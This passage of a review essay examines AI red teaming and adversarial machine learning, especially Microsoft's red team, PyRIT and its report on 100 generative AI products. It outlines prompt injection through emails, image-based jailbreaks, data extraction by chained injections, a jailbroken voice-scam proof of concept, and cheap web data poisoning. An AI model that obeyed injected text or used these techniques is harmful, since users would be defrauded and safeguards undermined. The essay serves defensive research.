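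McHale came away thinking that AI systems are brittle and "not that smart". Language models have made the "not that smart" part out of date. They can do work that the image classifiers in the book could not, but people can still trick them. The book's many examples of silly mistakes may therefore mislead a reader today into thinking that only unintelligent systems are insecure.

Language models have also made it possible to attack a system in plain English, whereas computing the stop-sign stickers required full access to a classifier. Fortune reported that Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer got a Google system to label malware harmless by adding a line that said it was safe to use. This supports the book's claim that attacks need little skill better than some of its own examples do. But the book lists no chapter on prompt injection or jailbreaks. Its example of a chatbot newer than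 Tay is Meta's BlenderBot 3, from 2022, which repeated conspiracy theories about the American election.

The publisher says in its description on the O'Reilly page that public attention to the issue "has never been scarcer". This claim dated the fastest. Three months after the book was published, about 2,200 people competed to find flaws in eight language models at the DefCon hacker convention, with White House officials closely involved.

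The book's concern about poisoning has held up better. According to McHale's notes, it says an attacker can poison a model by altering 0.1 percent of its data. The Fortune article describes a study, co-written by Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, in which 0.01 percent was enough and the attack could cost as little as $60. The researchers waited for the addresses of websites used as training data to expire, then bought them and put bad data there. This is evidence against Raff and colleagues' view that poisoning is impractical, at least for models trained on the open web.

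### When an attack protects someone

Siva Kumar's policy essays take a less one-sided view of attackers than the book does. He wrote *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) with Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School, Jonathon Penney of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They begin by observing that a face-recognition system cannot tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, and they argue that people who defend machine learning should ask whom they are defending it against.

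They describe good uses for several kinds of attack. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest so that software does not recognise the faces. A person could use membership inference to find out whether a face-recognition company had trained on their photograph, which might help them sue. If a bank uses a secret model to decide who gets credit, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it discriminates by race or sex. Defences that stop criminals from using these attacks also block the good uses.

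Defences can also lead to more surveillance. In the paper's scenario, protesters wear masks and the state adopts software that recognises masked faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to special glasses, until the state stops relying on facial recognition and identifies people by how they walk.

Albert and colleagues borrow their remedies from efforts to control commercial spyware. They argue that companies should adopt the UN's principles on business and human rights, turn away governments with bad records, and refuse to harden systems against protesters. They also want companies to build tools that log how customers use them and shut down when misused. They acknowledge that voluntary measures have not worked well against spyware. Logging poses another problem, because a log of attempted attacks on a face-recognition system could list the protesters it failed to identify.

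Such attacks may also protect people less than hoped. Siva Kumar and Anderson show a sweater patterned to hide its wearer from cameras, but add that it generally fails outside controlled settings. The paper's clearest influence is probably on Siva Kumar's own later work. The book's broad definition of an adversary includes people who resist face recognition, and according to McHale's notes, it discusses a defence that protected 70 percent of white men's faces but only 17 percent of black women's.

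### Researchers' legal risks and insurance

The same four people wrote *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), about whether researchers who attack AI systems break the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, dates from 1984, and Congress has widened it since. Testing any system in use could violate it, and security researchers have long said this discourages useful work. The paper was meant to show lawyers how confusing the law is and researchers what legal risks they face.

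The confusion arises because much of the statute depends on unauthorised access, while many attacks on AI use access the attacker already has. A separate provision covers damage, defined as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Poisoning could fit that definition fairly easily, but it is harder to say what someone damages by showing a classifier a misleading picture, since the picture doesn't change the model.

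Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, find that the risks under this and related laws are now better understood and in some respects considerably lower. But they warn that anti-fraud laws can also apply to research that involves deception. Attacks on AI systems often work by deceiving them, so researchers may still need a lawyer.

Siva Kumar also wrote "The Case for AI Insurance" with Frank Nagle for the *Harvard Business Review*. In the passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, they write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and Tesla have all had AI systems tricked or misled, and that most leaders do not know their own organisations' risks. Insurance could help with that, because insurers have a reason to inspect customers' systems and charge careless customers more. But to set a price, an insurer needs to know how often attacks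 happen and what they cost. These figures are lacking, which makes it hard to insure a model or to decide whether to harden it.

### The 2023 workshop report

In July 2022 Siva Kumar helped organise a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), came out a month before the book and is much calmer in tone. The book quotes the warning that attacks are already happening, while Musser and colleagues write that they have mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real hackers. They also think researchers spend too much effort on unrealistic attacks, such as those in which the attacker can change individual pixels.

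Their 11 recommendations mostly extend existing security practice to AI. They saw no need for a separate system to record and rate AI flaws, but warned that these flaws differ from ordinary ones. A company may have to retrain a model to fix a flaw, at great expense and with some loss of accuracy, or may be unable to fix it. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a flaw, since wearing sunglasses makes face recognition less reliable even when no attack is intended. For these reasons, they expected companies to keep using models with known weaknesses and to limit the damage in other ways.

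It advised against new anti-hacking rules for AI, because malicious attacks are probably illegal already and a new offence might expose honest researchers to prosecution. It asked regulators to explain how their existing powers apply, and noted that the Federal Trade Commission could already charge a company with deceptive practices for exaggerating how robust its model is.

Two of the report's requests have since been at least partly met, though not necessarily because of it. Musser and colleagues complained that official guidance on AI security was vague, and NIST (2025) has published a detailed classification of attacks and countermeasures. They also wanted companies to share information about attacks in confidence, and MITRE's work with 16 companies on ATLAS is a step in that direction.

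## Red teaming generative AI at Microsoft

Siva Kumar's team had to rebuild its methods for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, because the attacks the team had developed against earlier machine-learning systems did not work on language models. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," he told CSO Online in June 2026. He did not name the tool, but it may have been Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021 to automate the testing of AI systems.

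A language model writes open-ended text rather than picking a label from a fixed list as a classifier does, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The answer can also differ each time. Dane Sherrets of the security firm HackerOne told CSO that the same attack might work once in 100 tries, or 90 times. A tester who gets one bad answer still has to find out how often it happens.

### From hostile states to ordinary users

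Siva Kumar's team has imitated hostile states since it started, and it now also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". According to CSO, curious users with no special expertise found many of the most significant jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some failures happen without an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot described a nonexistent refund policy for bereaved passengers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court.

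The job also grew to include safety, which here means preventing harmful output such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Ray describes how this happened in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. While Siva Kumar's security experts were looking for weaknesses, Forough Poursabzi was leading Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people. The two groups began working together and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By 2024 the team's members spoke 17 languages. When the team finds a problem, a separate team measures how serious it is, and other groups at Microsoft deal with it.

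### PyRIT

In 2024 Microsoft released the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, or PyRIT, a free program that automates much of the work of attacking a language model. The user sets a goal, such as getting a chatbot to produce a certain kind of forbidden content. PyRIT supplies starting prompts, rewrites them in different forms, and can carry on a conversation with the target, adapting as it goes. It then scores the answers, often using another language model. Because it can repeat an attack many times, it can also estimate how often the attack works.

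Siva Kumar thinks the field needs more tools like PyRIT. "Show me tools. Show me frameworks," he said in a January 2025 CRN interview, *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*. But his team acknowledges that PyRIT is as useful to an attacker as to a tester.

### The 100-product report

The interview accompanied *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Siva Kumar wrote with 25 Microsoft colleagues. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some were models, and others were applications built on models, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

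Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack or failure in five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. They match the methods to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS where they can. The actor may be an ordinary user who means no harm. The table applies these five parts to a hypothetical email assistant and to two of the team's real operations.

| Part | Email assistant | Video service | Chatbot |
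|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises emails | AI application that processes videos | Chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | Scammer | Hostile user | Person in distress |
| Methods | Email with hidden instructions | Scan of the service, then a malicious video file | Long conversations about grief or self-harm |
| Weakness | Model confuses text in an email with its real instructions | Outdated video software | Poor safety training |
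| Impact | Malicious link in the summary, leading to stolen data or malware | Access to internal resources | Harm to the person's mental health |

In the email case, the scammer never interacts with the assistant directly. The victim asks for an ordinary summary, the assistant reads the scammer's email along with the rest, and the hidden text changes its answer. The damage depends on the link and on whether the victim clicks it.

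The report's eight lessons, in paraphrase, are:

1. Start with what a system can do and where people use it. A small model that cannot read a certain encoding does not need testing with attacks written in it.
2. Simple attacks are often enough.
3. Red teaming is different from safety benchmarking.
4. Automation lets a team test for more risks.
5. Human judgement remains crucial. Language models can recognise hate speech, but they are less reliable at judging answers about medicine or weapons.
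6. Safety harms are common but hard to measure. It is probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content on purpose.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones. The weakness in the video service was an old kind of flaw in an outdated component.
8. The work of securing AI will never be complete.

In *On Generative AI Security*, Schneier (2025) found these lessons more useful than the "three takeaways" in Microsoft's blog post, though he has written two papers with Siva Kumar and so is not a disinterested judge. One of his readers objected to the lesson on automation, arguing that automation only speeds up the search for known kinds of flaw. Another replied that a faster and more complete search is still a gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues would probably accept both points, since they rely on people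 to define new kinds of harm.

The lessons may also be older than much of the evidence. Fifteen months before the report came out, Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023) advertised a talk in which Siva Kumar would present eight lessons from Microsoft's case studies. If they were largely the same eight, many of the later operations illustrated lessons Microsoft had already drawn.

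### Simple attacks and the phishing study

Academic attacks on machine learning often use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the model's output. These attacks usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Microsoft's red team found that basic methods often work as well or better. One model that read both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. In another operation, the team extracted private user data by chaining several handwritten prompt injections.

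For evidence from real attackers, the report relies on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson (Siva Kumar's co-author on the book) and colleagues. A security company gave the researchers the logs of a commercial detector that uses a web page's appearance to judge whether it is phishing. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as "uncertain" and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

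The tricks were crude, and some pages used more than one. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe these as pages that "successfully evaded" the detector, which overstates the result. The detector had flagged them as uncertain for further review, and pages it confidently classified as legitimate would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues also picked the 100 pages by eye, which favoured crude tricks because gradient methods can produce changes too small to see. They admit that they cannot be certain how any page was made, and they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on one of the last slides of their 2023 conference talk.

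Their other evidence supports the same conclusion. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied a contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, in which four teams got a perfect score. The winning pair used expert knowledge of web pages and sent the detectors 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team automated its attack and sent 9,982. But the winners took 42 days, and the third-placed contestant, working alone, took 12, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

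The best argument for the lesson is that an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to spend more money or effort on a cleverer method. The lesson therefore depends on current defences, because attackers would have more reason to use advanced methods if simple ones stopped working. Researchers still cite the study because nothing better is available. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients.

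### Red teaming and benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human work but can find new harms. It can also account for where a model is used. The same model may be fairly harmless as a writing assistant and dangerous when it summarises patients' records.

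The report's example of a new harm is an automated scam. The team jailbroke a language model and connected it to software for recognising and producing speech, so that it could talk a victim into something risky. The team argues that no benchmark at the time would have covered the whole system. They present it as a proof of concept and do not report how many people it could persuade.

Another operation comes closer to a benchmark than the lesson suggests, because it used a fixed set of prompts and a scoring method. The team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, running each prompt 50 times, and labelling the results by hand. The report prints four of the images but not the totals, so readers cannot tell how biased the generator was or compare it with a later version.

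Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the two methods complement each other and that red-team findings can become new benchmarks. That seems right, because red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but somebody has to measure the failure before a company can tell whether a fix has worked.

### How much the report proves

The report is Microsoft's account of its own products. It does not name the products in its five case studies or give success rates for the attacks, even though PyRIT can estimate them. It describes a specific fix for only one of the five, the video service, whose developers updated the faulty component and cut it off from the network. The red team is responsible only for finding risks, which partly explains the missing information, but Microsoft could have added it from its product teams. The report is good evidence that these kinds of failure occur in real products, but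 much weaker evidence of how common they are or whether red teaming made the products safer.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already found similar gaps across the industry. They examined six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, a chatbot it released in February 2023. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers of only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and details of the fixes were often missing. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and governments treat it as an answer to every risk.

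Feffer and colleagues blame incentives as well as secrecy. A company's own team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team may recommend it but have no power to enforce it. But the sample cannot show how often red teams stop a release, because a company is unlikely to publish a report on a model it has quietly dropped. They also found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which supports Microsoft's lesson about benchmarks.

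Sander Schulhoff, who runs a large prompt-hacking competition, raises a different objection in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He argues that automated red teaming always finds something, because every current language model can be broken. A vendor can then use the alarming results to sell a filter that does not work. He and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested filters and other defences using attacks that adapted to each one, and broke all of them.

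Microsoft's report partly answers this. One successful attack on a model is indeed unsurprising, but it is useful to know how often the attack works and what an attacker could do with it in a particular product. Schulhoff largely agrees, since he recommends testing the connections between a model and other software. He sells red-teaming courses and private tests, so his advice suits his business, as a favourable view of red teaming suits Microsoft's.

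The same emphasis on whole systems answers part of the criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that the practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red teaming and ask how teams could standardise their reports. Their five-part model would help with standardisation, but it doesn't include a success rate or whether anybody fixed the problem.

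### Prompt injection and buffer overflows

The last lesson, that the work will never be complete, is partly a reply to Safe Superintelligence, a company whose founders describe safety as a technical problem to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can therefore make a jailbreak harder but not impossible. The result does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, which matters more in practice.

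They conclude that defenders should try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. One way is to alternate between attacking a system and fixing it, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. Laws can also help by requiring better security and punishing attackers. They predict that if all this continues, today's prompt injections will "eventually become the buffer overflows of the early 2000s", which they describe as largely under control but not gone.

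A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker make the computer run their data as instructions. The Code Red worm spread this way. Prompt injection looks similar, since a model treats text in an email as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that this resemblance is misleading. He mainly discusses SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but he applies the same reasoning to buffer overflows. Engineers can fix these flaws by enforcing the separation that computers make between data and instructions. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything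 before it. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

The two sides disagree less about what to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that anyone who gives a language model untrusted text must assume it could produce any output, including private information it has access to. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. This would stop the assistant in the email example from sending out private files, but the summary could still contain a malicious link unless another program removed it. Such limits also make assistants less useful, since one that has to read emails and forward some of them needs permission for both.

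Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not yet show that prompt injection is coming under control. Microsoft listed it among the known problems that AI agents make worse, and added seven new kinds of failure to the list after a year of red teaming deployed agents. Microsoft Research tested agents in a simulated market and found that smaller models, in which it included GPT-4o, were significantly vulnerable, unlike frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models may help, but a simulated market is a limited test, and developers are giving agents more access to tools and data.

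The forecast has no date, so none of this refutes it. It will probably turn out half right. Companies can limit the damage from prompt injection, but they will have to do it with safeguards outside the model, without the kind of fix that worked for memory errors. Even that could take a long time. David C notes that hackers described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases. He fears that companies are now building language models into their products in the same way.

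### Safety, persuasion and self-replication

Siva Kumar told Ray that security and safety are "different facets of the same coin", and he wants one team to look at all the risks of a system before customers get it. The same jailbreak can produce hate speech in one product and help a thief in another, so a team that looked for only one of these harms would miss the other.

But the two kinds of finding need different standards of proof. Security flaws are usually reproducible and fairly easy to rate, while people disagree about what counts as harmful speech. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with disputed risks like harmful speech, while 19 dealt only with risks that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data. They argue that this imbalance draws attention away from the undisputed risks. A combined team could neglect those risks in the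 same way, so it should report the two kinds of result separately.

His talks have also moved on to what he calls frontier harms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* had left open how to test for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, deception and replication (an AI system copying itself). The BlueHat Podcast's *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Previous Directions* (2025) presents a keynote in which he discussed persuasive AI, psychological harms and the poisoning of agents' memories. Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar* advertises a December 2025 talk on how to test for persuasion and self-replication. These descriptions show what he considers important but contain no test results.

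### The External Red Team Alliance

These subjects require knowledge that few security experts have. By 2026 Siva Kumar's team included a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist, but he no longer thinks a company can hire all the expertise it needs. When he announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, he wrote that many of the most dangerous failures depend on specialist knowledge, language or local conditions that no single internal team can fully cover. He considers outside expertise "essential" in many cases. He points to ordinary computer security, where independent researchers regularly find flaws that vendors would miss. The argument is convincing, though he gives no example of an AI failure that his team missed and an outsider found.

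The alliance's gifts to university laboratories are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not set deliverables or steer the research towards its products. This leaves the laboratories freer than a research contract would. Some study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, quoted in the announcement, says such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology. That access is valuable, but a company can withdraw it, and a researcher who hopes for another gift may hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. The announcement does not give the amounts of the gifts or explain how Microsoft chose the laboratories.

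The outside specialists who join Microsoft's own tests are in a weaker position than the laboratories because they work on systems that Microsoft controls. Their independence will depend on whether they may publish what they find, including flaws that Microsoft decides not to fix, which the announcement does not address. It also gives them no say over whether a product is released, so they could face the problem Feffer and colleagues described, of being able to recommend stopping a release but not to stop it.
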